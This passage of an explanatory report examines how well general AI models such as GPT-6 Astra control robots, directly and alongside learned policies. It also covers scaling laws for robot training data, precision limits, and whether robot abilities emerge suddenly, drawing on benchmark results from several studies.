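$$p_{\text{goal}} = p_{\text{start}} + \Delta p, \qquad q_{\text{goal}} = \Delta q \otimes q_{\text{start}}$$

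The symbol $\otimes$ means that one rotation follows the other.

Suppose a cup is 12 cm to the left of the hand and 5 cm below it, so it is 13 cm away in a straight line. The controller moves the hand at most 1 cm per step and by default takes at most ten steps per command, so the first command brings the hand about 10 cm closer. Astra then receives new images and the remaining error, and issues another command. It can also look up earlier images, and when it assesses the task as complete, it runs the simulator's check. The controller rejects commands that would exceed a joint's limits, but it doesn't check whether the arm will hit something.

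*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, calls arrangements like this one direct control. Conventional programs still calculate the joint angles and drive the motors, as they do with π0.7, but there is no learned robot policy. Hybrid control adds such a policy. In the tests with grippers, π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, proposes a chunk of 50 steps. Astra either lets the robot carry out the first one to fifteen of them or substitutes its own correction of one to five steps.

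### Picking, sorting and finding the way

The most impressive result for direct control comes from RoboLab, a set of simulated tasks for a single arm. The Galbot Team ran ten tasks five times each. Working alone, Astra succeeded in 49 of the 50 trials, compared with 18 for π0.5 and 17 for DreamZero. All three were tested zero-shot (without training examples of those tasks), but the two specialised policies had been trained on a large collection of robot recordings and Astra, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, had not. A gap of 31 trials is too large to be due to chance. The tasks suit a language model, though, because most of them consist of identifying an object from a description and putting it somewhere.

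RoboDojo is harder. Its simulated two-armed robots fold clothes, pack boxes and build towers. On ten of its tasks, again with five trials each, direct control succeeded in 13 of 50 trials (26%) and hybrid control in 24 (48%). The published results for π0.5 correspond to a success rate of about 16% on the same mix of tasks. That comparison somewhat favors Astra, because the Galbot Team took six of the ten tasks from the range where π0.5 had done worst.

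| Simulated tasks | Trials per method | Astra alone (direct) | Astra with π0.5 (hybrid) | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, single arm | 50 | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| RoboDojo, two arms | 50 | 26% | 48% | 16% (published results, reweighted) |
| RoboCasa365, arm on a moving base | 75 | 33% | 39% | 23% |
| Dexterous hands (partial credit, out of 100) | 50 | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |

Scores differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On RoboDojo's partial-credit score, Astra alone got 100 out of 100 for classifying objects and 60 for classifying them by a spoken-style description, where π0.5 got less than 1. For putting bottles in a bin, which takes little insight, Astra alone got 36 and π0.5 got about 80.

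Other groups found similar success rates over all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports a 22.5% success rate for Astra, ahead of the 40 public policies in its comparison. Zhou and colleagues report 26.9% in a setting they describe as zero-shot, although their software gave Astra a demonstration. According to *Understanding Robots*, Astra led the public ranking only briefly. A model can evidently lead this benchmark while failing about three attempts in four, so a high rank is little evidence that a model is useful.

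Astra also navigated well in simulated buildings, where each command is a short step forward or a turn. Following English route descriptions, it reached the goal in 46 of 50 episodes, compared with 36 for the best specialised systems in the Galbot Team's comparison. Given only the name of an object, it found the object in 41 of 50 episodes in one collection of buildings. It often took a roundabout route, however, and scored only 44% on a measure that gives less credit for a successful search when the route is longer than necessary.

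### Movements that have to be exact

The pattern reverses when a task tolerates little error. Huxiu reports a test in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Astra's depth perception may be part of the reason. Zhou and colleagues found that its distance estimates were off by an average of 2 to 4 cm in three example tasks, which is accurate enough to drop a block in a bowl but not to fit a piece into a slot. Giving Astra an exact depth map raised its success rate on four demanding tasks from 47.5% to 67.5%, but about a third of the attempts still failed for other reasons.

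Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, to isolate the problem. The objects are familiar and the instructions simple, but the movements have to satisfy tight geometric constraints. The robot has to turn a long bar so that it fits through a narrow opening, stand a book upright in a slot, or place a mug in a box with its handle facing a specified direction and then close the door. Astra succeeded in 4 of 36 scenes (11.1%). In one failure, it knocked over a vase while carrying a mango towards the right place. In another, the bar got stuck at the opening. Zhou and colleagues report scores only for Astra, so their results don't show whether a VLA would do better.

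On a real two-armed robot, Astra completed 10 of 25 attempts (40%) without an example, but results varied widely by task. It moved a block successfully in all five attempts. It never managed to grasp a mango that was longer than the gripper's opening and lay next to a peach, because it either took hold of the mango the wrong way round or drove the arm into the peach. It fitted a block into a tight cup twice. In some of these attempts, Astra grasped the block well but had turned the wrist so far that the joint reached its limit before the block was in place. While swapping fruit and vegetables on a shelf, it knocked the shelf over.

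These are mostly failures to anticipate how one movement will affect the next. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports stopping its trials on real robots because such failures made Astra's actions unsafe.

Zhou and colleagues summarise their simulated results in a way that exaggerates the contrast between tasks that require understanding and tasks that require precision. They labelled 164 tasks by what each one requires, some with several labels, and found a success rate of 73% for understanding and 36% for precision. However, nearly half of the precision trials come from one benchmark with humanlike hands, on which Astra did badly at everything, and that benchmark is not included in the understanding figure. Without it, the precision figure rises to about 51%. The gap is still real, since tasks that require understanding have the higher success rate in each of the four benchmarks that include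 both kinds.

### Hands and legs

A hand with many joints is much harder to control than a gripper that opens and closes. On the Galbot Team's ten tasks with such a hand, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100, and it often pushed an object away while closing the fingers. A π0.5 policy trained on 100 demonstrations of each task scored 44.2. Hybrid control, in which Astra corrected π0.5, scored 61.6, although Astra's corrections made up only 12% of the steps the robot carried out. The scores give credit for partial progress, so they aren't success rates.

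Another experiment began with the object already in the hand, so grasping was not a factor. Astra had to keep a block turning at a steady speed, and the Galbot Team compared it with a policy trained on the task by reinforcement learning. Both held on to the block in all five runs. The trained policy kept the block close to the required angle 63.5% of the time. Astra did so only 4.4% of the time because it turned the block too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers must let go and take a new hold while the others support it, but Astra mostly kept the same grip.

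Astra did worse at walking. The Galbot Team had it plan the movements of a humanoid robot across a simulated obstacle course, while a separate learned controller tried to follow the plan. Each plan covered half a second in 25 frames of 65 numbers, so Astra had to produce 1,625 numbers for one coherent movement. None of its five attempts reached the goal. In the first, the robot fell after 9.8 seconds. In the fifth, it stayed upright for the full 30 seconds but finished 6.5 metres short. PASSAGE, a planner trained for this purpose, reached the goal in about 13 seconds. Astra received notes on its earlier attempts each time, so the five attempts are not independent and count as a single case.

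Astra does much better when it has less to control. When pretrained controllers coordinated the body and Astra only chose commands such as speed, direction or the position of the hands, it beat the best published scores of three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks. But it had information about the simulated scene that a real robot's cameras would not provide.

### Examples in the prompt

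A VLA usually learns a new task through further training. A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters (in-context learning). Zhou and colleagues tested whether in-context learning works for movements. They ran each of five difficult simulated tasks ten times per condition, varying what Astra received from a recording of the same task in a somewhat different scene.

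Astra succeeded in 64% of attempts without an example, and in 64% when given only frames from a video of the task. A written description of the steps raised the rate to 78%, and video frames with the recorded movements raised it to 82%. All three together raised it to 86%. With 50 attempts per condition, the difference between 64% and 86% is probably real, but the difference between 82% and 86% is only two attempts and could be chance.

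The gains were larger on harder tasks. Examples raised the number of successes on LIBERO-GeoMotion from 4 of 36 scenes to 18. On the real robot, a single example raised it from 10 of 25 attempts to 20. After one example of pouring, Astra emptied two objects from a cup in one go, which the example had not shown, so it was not simply replaying what it had received.

Examples can also reduce performance. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* found that a single demonstration from another layout lowered the overall success rate. Zhou and colleagues found that supplying only the first and last images of a recording cut success to 46%. Perhaps an example helps when it explains a method and misleads when it mainly shows where things were, but nobody has tested this directly.

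Language models could already learn in context, so the fact that they can also do it when controlling robots is evidence that this capability is a continuation of existing algorithms. This evidence is more specific than a good average score, because the same mechanism works on a new kind of output.

### Thirty seconds of walking in almost three hours

The final walking attempt needed 250 calls to Astra, which took 39.86 seconds each on average, for 30 seconds of movement. The ratio of thinking time to movement is

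$$\frac{250 \times 39.86}{30} \approx 332.$$

Astra was therefore about 330 times too slow to control the robot in real time. The attempt was possible only because the simulator paused during every call, for about two and three-quarter hours in total. On average, the robot carried out only 0.12 seconds of each half-second plan before the next call. If the robot had carried out every plan in full, Astra would still have been about 80 times too slow. By comparison, PASSAGE takes about 0.08 seconds per plan.

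A delay matters more when things keep moving while Astra reasons. A block stays on the table, but a robot that has lost its balance falls. This explains some of the difference between the good results on sorting and the bad ones on walking, but not all of it. Even when the simulator paused for as long as Astra needed, the robot still failed to walk properly. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, nothing moves unless Astra issues a command, so even their conveyor belt task doesn't test quick reactions.

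Even where delay is tolerable, controlling a robot with a general-purpose model takes a lot of time and computation. In the Galbot Team's tests, an attempt took 7.8 minutes on average on one of the easier benchmarks and 28 minutes on RoboDojo, around ten times as long as a small VLA needs. Each direct-control attempt on RoboDojo used about 23 million tokens, most of them earlier material that the model processed again.

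Hybrid control saves a limited number of tokens because Astra still has to review the movements it doesn't make. On RoboDojo, the learned policy supplied 86% of the steps, but token use fell by only 45%. On the tasks with a moving base, hybrid control needed more calls than direct control. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton whom Understanding Robots interviewed, doesn't expect Astra to "just take over everything" in robotics, since it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on board, so a robot would need a smaller model for when its connection fails.

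### A large model that doesn't stop to think

A large model doesn't have to be this slow. Much of Astra's delay comes from reasoning in text before each movement, and a policy can use a large model's knowledge without that step. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with 552 billion parameters, and keeps it unchanged during robot training. Images and instructions pass through the first half of the model, which generates no text. The internal results go to an action head trained from scratch by flow matching. On four H200 data-centre chips, the system produces an action chunk in 216 milliseconds, compared with 115 milliseconds on one chip for a version with a 2-billion-parameter backbone.

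Freezing the backbone makes this a useful companion to the Astra tests. Whatever the action head gets from the backbone, the backbone must have learned before the experiment. (Whether DeepSeek's training data included robots is a separate matter, as it is for Astra.)

On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, the version with the large backbone did about as well as the smaller one with a fifth of the demonstrations. The 552-billion-parameter version succeeded in 87.8% of attempts after 10 demonstrations per task, and the 2-billion-parameter version succeeded in 85.6% after 50. Each figure is based on 500 attempts, so the two-point gap could be due to chance.

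Even that depends on how long the training lasts. Yu and colleagues trained every version for 5,000 steps. With five demonstrations per task, the small version scored 39.4% after 5,000 steps and 69.6% after 40,000, while the large one stayed at about 77%. The gap shrank from 38 points to about 8. Much of the large backbone's advantage on these tasks came from learning faster, not from being able to learn something the small one couldn't. The large backbone kept more of its advantage on a set of longer tasks.

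They also tested the system on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The large version succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the small one in 4 of 10. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. All the failures happened during insertion. A more informative comparison is with a third version, which used the same action head on the backbone of π0.5. That backbone is also small but had already been trained on a lot of robot data, and this version succeeded 8 times. On this task, a small backbone with robot training therefore did almost as well as a huge one with broad knowledge.

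The experiment can't separate the effect of size on the gains from the effects of other differences between the models. The smaller backbones come from other model families. DeepSeek's model uses only a fraction of its 552 billion parameters for each token, so that total is not comparable with the 32 billion of a model that uses all its parameters. It also represented each observation with 568 tokens instead of 212, which may have preserved more detail. Yu and colleagues trained each version only once.

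The results between 2 and 32 billion parameters are also a reason for caution. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, four backbones in that range scored between 43% and 46% with 100 demonstrations per task, and the larger ones did not consistently score higher. The 552-billion version scored 55%. On a benchmark that alters familiar scenes, a 32-billion backbone scored lowest, at 23%, and the 552-billion one scored highest, at 45%. The sixteenfold increase from 2 to 32 billion made no consistent difference on either test, while the further seventeenfold increase made a large difference but also involved a change of model family. ScaleVLA shares several authors with the Galbot study, so neither independently confirms the other.

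A DeepSeek-Flash model controlled a robot badly through text commands in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, yet a model from the same line was the best backbone in ScaleVLA. The versions may differ. If the comparison holds, a model can contain knowledge that is useful for movement but be unable to express it as commands, and its poor direct control would lead us to underestimate what general training provides.

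### What carries over

The Galbot Team's tests with a moving base show most clearly what general training contributes and what robot data contribute. On single tasks from π0.5's training, π0.5 alone succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts and Astra alone in 7. On unfamiliar combinations of steps, π0.5 alone succeeded in 1 of 25 attempts and Astra alone in 14. Adding π0.5 to Astra lowered Astra's 14 successes to 9. Astra was better at working out what to do in a new situation, and π0.5 was better at movements it had been trained on.

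Recognising objects, planning steps and following a description therefore transfer well to robots. The ability to correct mistakes transfers in part. In a disk-stacking task, Astra once blocked π0.5's proposed release because the disk was still above the stack, lowered the hand a little, and then let π0.5 finish. That system completed 5 of 10 trials. At other times Astra's corrections moved the disk away from its target, and in another task it misclassified an egg lying on its side as upright. In the coffee-mug and lettuce-washing tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and neither version with Astra succeeded in any.

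The abilities to control contact, coordinate many joints and react quickly have not transferred so far, at least not in a form that Astra can use by issuing commands. ScaleVLA suggests that part of the problem is how the model outputs actions, since its frozen backbone seemed to help most during insertion, the part of the charger task with the most contact. ScaleVLA still needed about 300 robot recordings to achieve this.

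Astra failed at the experiment with the turning block, but ordinary reinforcement learning, with practice on that one task, did far better from the same starting positions. Astra's failure there came from a lack of practice, which a known algorithm can supply for a single task in simulation. This counts against taking the failures as a sign that robots need something new, as a supporter of the embodiment view might.

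## Do robots improve gradually as data and models grow?

If a robot can get better with practice, somebody can measure how much it gains from each further hour of training data. Researchers usually summarise their measurements of this as a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates error to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation spent on training. The simplest form is a power law:

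$$\text{error} = a\,N^{-b}$$

Here $N$ is the amount of data, $a$ sets the starting level and $b$ sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much data, which is about 10 times as much when $b = 0.3$. At that rate, a robot that fails 40% of its attempts after training on 1,000 hours of recordings would fail 20% after 10,000 hours, 10% after 100,000 and 5% after a million. Doubling the data would remove about a fifth of the remaining failures.

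For language models, these curves have been reliable enough that developers use small training runs to forecast the error of large ones. If this also worked for robots, it would be good evidence that their abilities improve continuously. Under AI Impacts' definition, progress that matches an extrapolation of the past trend is not a discontinuity.

A smooth curve can't show which tasks will become possible, though, because the error is an average across tasks. A robot that fails 20% of the time at each of ten household tasks has the same average error as one that does eight of them perfectly and can't do the other two at all.

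The curve also plots error against data rather than time. If a company collects a hundred times more data in one year, a law with $b = 0.3$ predicts that three quarters of the errors will disappear that year. This could easily count as a jump on AI Impacts' measure.

### The first robot curves

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, analysed 327 papers and found that power laws described the results best. For simulated robots, the average exponent for data was 0.30, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.36, so halving the error would take between 7 and 17 times the data. That average includes only curves that a power law fitted fairly well, so it probably makes results across the field look more regular than they are. Sartor and Thompson also warn that most of the studies had few data points, and that robot models don't show the predictable proportions between data, model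 size and computation that language-model developers rely on.

How much a robot improves with more data depends heavily on the kind of data. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a policy fell short of the maximum score in new places and with new objects. The shortfall followed an approximate power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. When those numbers were fixed, the paper found no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. More recordings in the same kitchen may therefore do little to help a robot work in a different one.

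Each of their fits had only six data points, so they left out a term for the error that would remain however much data one collected. Without this term, the predicted error always falls towards zero as data grows, so extending the curve to much larger datasets is optimistic.

### More hours, fewer failures

The largest recent collections are much bigger, though scaling experiments don't always use all of them. Xiaomi trained its robot model on over 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with hand-held grippers, without a robot. The scaling test in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used only about 20,000 of those hours because computation was limited. The engineers trained four versions of a 5-billion-parameter model, on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of this subset. They then gave each version the same further training on robot recordings and tested it in unfamiliar surroundings on four tasks,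 such as storing shoes and packing a bag.

The success rate was 26% without the hand-held recordings, 53% with an eighth of them and 75% with all of them. The last doubling added 6 points. Xiaomi's engineers fitted no formula to these results, but the exponent is easy to estimate. Failures fell from 47% to 25% while the data grew eightfold, so

$$b = \frac{\ln(47/25)}{\ln 8} \approx 0.30.$$

This matches Sartor and Thompson's average almost exactly, which must be partly luck. If the curve continued, 100,000 hours of data would give a success rate of about 85%. Reaching 99% would take roughly 800 million hours, or about 90,000 years of continuous recording. That figure is not a reliable forecast, because it extends a curve based on an eightfold range of data by a factor of about 40,000. But it shows how slow progress would be if more of the same data were the only way to improve.

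The success rate also rose with model size. With all 20,000 hours of data, it was 61% for the model with about 2 billion parameters, 75% for the one with 5 billion and 79% for the one with 10 billion. In ScaleVLA, backbones of 2 to 32 billion parameters showed no such steady gain. Model size affected the error in predicting recorded movements less than the amount of data did, and Xiaomi's engineers conclude that the supply of data is probably the main constraint.

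Dyna Robotics (2026), an American start-up, claims a scaling law over a much wider range. It trained its world action model, DYNA-2, on more than a million hours of first-person video of people at work, containing no robots. The company trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, and says in its announcement that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data".

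The results in Dyna's technical report are bumpier than that. Before giving the models any robot data, the company had them predict the recorded movements in 39 robot tasks. The mean squared errors were 0.180, 0.174, 0.124 and 0.117. The first tenfold increase in video therefore removed about 3% of the error, the second 29% and the third 6%. Dyna's fitted law is

$$\text{error} = 0.306\,D^{-0.0713}$$

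where $D$ is the number of hours. With so small an exponent, halving the error would take about 17,000 times as much video. The direction of the trend is clear, but four points that fall mostly in one step are weak support for the word "smoothly".

Performance on physical robots rose much more than the prediction error fell. Dyna gave each version up to ten hours of robot data per task, and the average score on 14 tasks went from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53%. The announcement advertises a rise from 20% to 80–90% in high-precision manufacturing, but topicqueue points out in the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that this figure comes from a single task. The average rose gradually, but the score for turning the key of a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and jumped to 90% at a million. If all tasks count equally in the average, this one accounts for about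 six of the last eight points, and the other thirteen gained less than two points each on average.

topicqueue also reports that the Chinese retailer JD found no flattening between about 5,300 and 53,000 hours of human video. That is a shorter range, and also a company's own result, but it makes Dyna's general claim somewhat more believable.

### Forecasting a larger model

None of these experiments checked whether results from small models predict those of larger ones. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), from a project at Meta, did. RoboJEPA is a world model, not a policy. Given recent camera images and a proposed action, it predicts a compressed numerical description of what the cameras will record next, instead of the pixels. To choose the robot's actions, a planning program tries out many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome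 is closest to a picture of the goal.

The researchers trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. They measured the average prediction error over nine future steps in unfamiliar scenes, took the lowest error at each level of computation $C$, and fitted

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}.$$

$E$ is the error that remains however much computation is used, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Unlike in an ordinary power law, the exponent changes as computation grows. When fitted only to models with up to 2 billion parameters, the formula predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on real-robot recordings to within 0.0006. An ordinary power law was off by 0.0020. The errors themselves were a little over 0.2.

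This is the best evidence so far that a robot model's error can follow a predictable curve, although the test was not entirely independent. Zholus and colleagues chose this formula from four candidates because it best predicted the errors of the two largest models. The errors were also already near the floor, $E$, which left little room for a forecast to go wrong. At $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the fitted curve for real-robot recordings is less than a tenth above $E$. A later training method lowered the floor, so it isn't fixed by physics.

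Lower prediction error led to better planning on simple simulated tasks, such as moving the hand to a given position, but not reliably when the arm had to go around an obstacle. On obstacle tasks, smaller models often beat larger ones, and a 300-million-parameter model scored higher than one with a billion. The researchers suspected the problem was that the models had been trained to predict from their own predictions for only two steps, while planning required predictions further ahead. After they extended this training to ten steps and added sharper images in the last phase, performance rose steadily with computation.

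On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a target in 27%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 60%, 30% and 21%. For π0.5, they were 5%, 0% and 53%. The comparison with π0.5 is not a fair one, because it received text instructions instead of a goal picture and was trained differently. Still, moving objects to a target was the hardest task for the first two models and the easiest for π0.5, which makes it difficult to place robots on a single scale of ability.

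### Breadth and depth

Most of these studies examine whether a robot can handle more objects, places and tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this breadth and contrasts it with depth, which means doing a known task more accurately and reliably. A home robot needs breadth, while a robot that assembles the same device all day needs depth. Breadth and depth can require very different amounts of data.

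Xu's group trained more than 100 policies in simulation on three tasks. In one, the robot had to push a square peg into a square hole, and the researchers varied the clearance from 10 mm down to 4 mm. At each clearance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent shrank as the clearance decreased.

| Clearance between peg and hole | Fitted exponent $b$ | Data needed to halve the failure rate |
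|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as much |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |

The exponent in the earlier example, 0.3, therefore depends on how accurate the movement has to be, even when the robot, algorithm and task stay the same.

Xu and colleagues then fitted a second law, for the number of demonstrations $N$ needed to reach a chosen success rate at clearance $P$:

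$$\ln N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

The constant $c$ is the tightest clearance the system can approach, and $m$ and $n$ depend on the chosen success rate. As $P$ gets close to $c$, the denominator approaches zero and the required data grow without limit. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 mm, and $m$ was 8.59 for a 50% success rate. Going from 10 mm to 5 mm therefore raises $m/(P-c)$ from 1.12 to 3.24, which multiplies the required data by $e^{2.12}$, or about 8. Going from 5 mm to 4 mm multiplies the data by a further factor of about 7.

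For a 90% success rate, the formula gives a more than thousandfold increase in the data required between 10 mm and 5 mm. That figure is unreliable because Xu's group had to extrapolate some of the required amounts of data, and the exponents in the table, together with their fitted starting levels, imply a roughly eightyfold increase. Either increase would make collecting more demonstrations a poor strategy for very tight fits.

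Changing the system worked much better. $c$ was 3.85 mm without a wrist camera and 2.35 mm with one, and it fell to 1.27 mm when the researchers replaced the demonstrations. The original demonstrator, a scripted program, made small corrective movements at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. Its replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers discarded the failures, and the remaining recordings were easier to learn from.

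These results come from one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each combination of clearance and data. They also depend on simulated contact. topicqueue describes a comparison of three physics simulators against measured motion. None was accurate across all the tasks, and sudden contact was among the worst cases. The exact limits may differ on a real robot.

The precision law supports the continuity view because it describes gradual, predictable change. But it also predicts that progress will nearly stop unless somebody improves the cameras, the demonstrations or some other part of the system.

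### Why the language-model argument is weaker for robots

The expectation of steady progress in robotics comes largely from language models, and several steps in carrying it over to robots need separate evidence.

Error on unseen data measures a robot's performance less directly than a language model's, because the language model is tested on text, which is what it produces. A robot's error on unseen recordings measures how closely its movements match those of a demonstrator, who may have used only one of several good ways to do the task. Xu and colleagues found that the robot's error did not reliably track success, so they counted completed attempts instead.

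Whether extra data appears to help can also depend on whether error is measured on recordings of robots or of humans. In one experiment, Dyna kept the human recordings with movement labels at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours of video without such labels. Error on the robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while error on unseen human recordings rose by about 4%.

Robot data also varies with the robot's body, whereas text has much the same form wherever it comes from. An hour of data from a two-armed robot with grippers may be of little use in training a humanoid with fingers. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a training method that shares the parts of an action that different robots have in common, such as opening and closing a gripper, and keeps the rest separate. It also trains the backbone with three kinds of action output at once, so that the backbone doesn't learn only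 what suits one of them. Changing only the backbone's parameters, with the same final training data and procedure, raised scores by 7.6 to 21.4 points. On a humanoid that wasn't included in the backbone's training, the new model scored 49.5% with a fifth of the usual data, while an earlier NVIDIA model scored 47.6% with all of it. A better method can thus replace a fivefold increase in data, and a scaling law fitted to the old method would not have predicted this.

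Some of the smoothness comes from how researchers choose their setups. Zholus and colleagues found early on that their models scaled predictably with one image encoder but not with its predecessor, so they used the first for the study. In a ball-rolling task, Xu's group found almost no relation between the amount of data and success until they enlarged the network. A power law then fitted the results nearly perfectly. Both decisions were sensible, but as a result the published curves describe setups in which scaling already works.

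Measuring success also takes a lot of time and labor. A computer can score a language model on millions of words overnight, while a physical robot has to attempt the task, and someone usually has to put everything back afterwards. Xiaomi's last doubling of data raised the success rate from 69% to 75%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, by the usual statistical standard, would require nearly 900 attempts with each model. With only 50 attempts each, a real gain of 6 points would usually go undetected.

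Companies also run most of the large tests themselves. Dyna designed and scored its own, and topicqueue reports that it has released neither the model nor the code, although 27 of the 39 prediction tasks come from a public dataset that outsiders could use. Results can depend heavily on where a model is tested. Dyna says DYNA-2 and its predecessor both passed nearly every test on the company's premises, but at customers' sites DYNA-2 passed 87% and its predecessor 46%. Evaluation settings can matter just as much. According to topicqueue, an outside team tested LeWorldModel, another world model, under two sets of settings that its developers had published, and the same trained model scored 14% under one and 84% under the other. Xiaomi has released its model and evaluation scripts, so other groups can check its benchmark results.

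Finally, there is no long series of comparable results in which to look for a sudden improvement. RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, dates from March 2026, and RoboDojo from July.

Running older policies on a new test can give a rough trend. In the RoboCasa365 comparison in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Diffusion Policy, a method from 2023, scores 6.1%, and π0.5, from April 2025, scores 16.9%. Xiaomi's score of 57.4% in mid-2026 is about five years ahead of a straight line through those two results, and only about one year ahead of an exponential curve through them. Both figures are below the ten-year threshold for a substantial jump, but a trend based on two policies designed for different purposes is too uncertain to rule out such a jump.

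## Do new abilities appear suddenly in larger robot models?

In Dyna's experiment, the score for the lockbox task jumped from 0% to 90% in one step, while the average over all tasks rose gradually. Language model researchers have argued for years about whether such jumps are real.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed abilities, including arithmetic, that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong, and adding parameters barely helped until the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored well above zero.

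Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and the digits are independent, it gets a whole answer of $L$ digits right with probability

$$p^L.$$

The chance of getting every token in an answer right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even if $p$, the chance of getting each token right, rises steadily. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic curves became smooth. They also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a harsher score.

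In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against a model's training error instead of its size. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance level until the error fell below a particular value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

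### Ten steps in a row

Robot tasks are especially prone to this effect because so many of them are sequences of steps that must all succeed. Making a coffee might take ten steps, and a robot that drops the cup at step seven fails the whole task. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the robot completes all ten in $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 99% it succeeds in 90%.

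The illustrative scaling law from the previous section, in which halving the failures takes ten times as much data, shows how this would look to somebody who only counts finished coffees:

| Hours of training data | Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 1 million | 95% | 60% |
| about 210 million | 99% | 90% |

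As the data grows from 1,000 to a million hours, the robot goes from almost never making a coffee to making one more often than not, although its skill at each step follows an ordinary power law. This rise is spread over three tenfold increases in data, so tests at each of those sizes would show the success rate climbing, but tests at only the smallest and largest sizes would not.

The increase from 11% to 90% is a real change in the robot's usefulness, even if no new kind of skill lies behind it, because a customer who wants coffee has no use for eight steps out of ten. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden change in usefulness. Schaeffer's argument is sometimes taken to mean that such jumps are illusions, which is wrong for robots.

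The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the robot never retries a failed step. If it can notice a failure and try the step once more, with the same 80% chance of success, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the robot finishes 66% of its coffees instead of 11%. Learning to notice and repeat a failed step is a small addition to the robot's skills, but it can increase the completion rate sixfold without improving the robot's movements.

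Testing robots on only a few attempts makes the jump look even sharper. A robot that succeeds at each step 80% of the time has about a one in ten chance of failing all 20 attempts at a ten-step task. A researcher could then record 0% and mistake the next model's success for a new ability.

### Learning from people

The best-documented claim of emergence in robots comes from *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a study by Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech. It concerns the ability to learn from video of people. Such video is easy to record, but a human hand looks and moves differently from a gripper. Engineers have often corrected for this difference manually, for instance by using an image generator to replace the human hands in a video with robot hands.

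Kareer and colleagues left out the bridging. People wore a camera on the head, and in some recordings one on each wrist, while they repeated a task. Software reconstructed 17 points on each hand and used the palm and two fingers to compute a position and orientation comparable to those of a gripper. The researchers then treated the person as one more kind of robot in training, with the same objectives as for the others. The human data lacked only the timing for opening and closing the gripper, because it is hard to measure how open a hand is while it is holding something. The policy had to learn that timing from robot recordings.

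The researchers trained π0.5 further on a mixture of half human recordings and half robot recordings of the most similar task. The human recordings came to between three and five hours per task, and only they contained the situation being tested. For example, the robot recordings showed eggs being placed in cartons, but only the human recordings showed them being sorted by colour.

| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Without human recordings | With them |
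|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away spices | the kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the bedroom used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs (share sorted correctly) | sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

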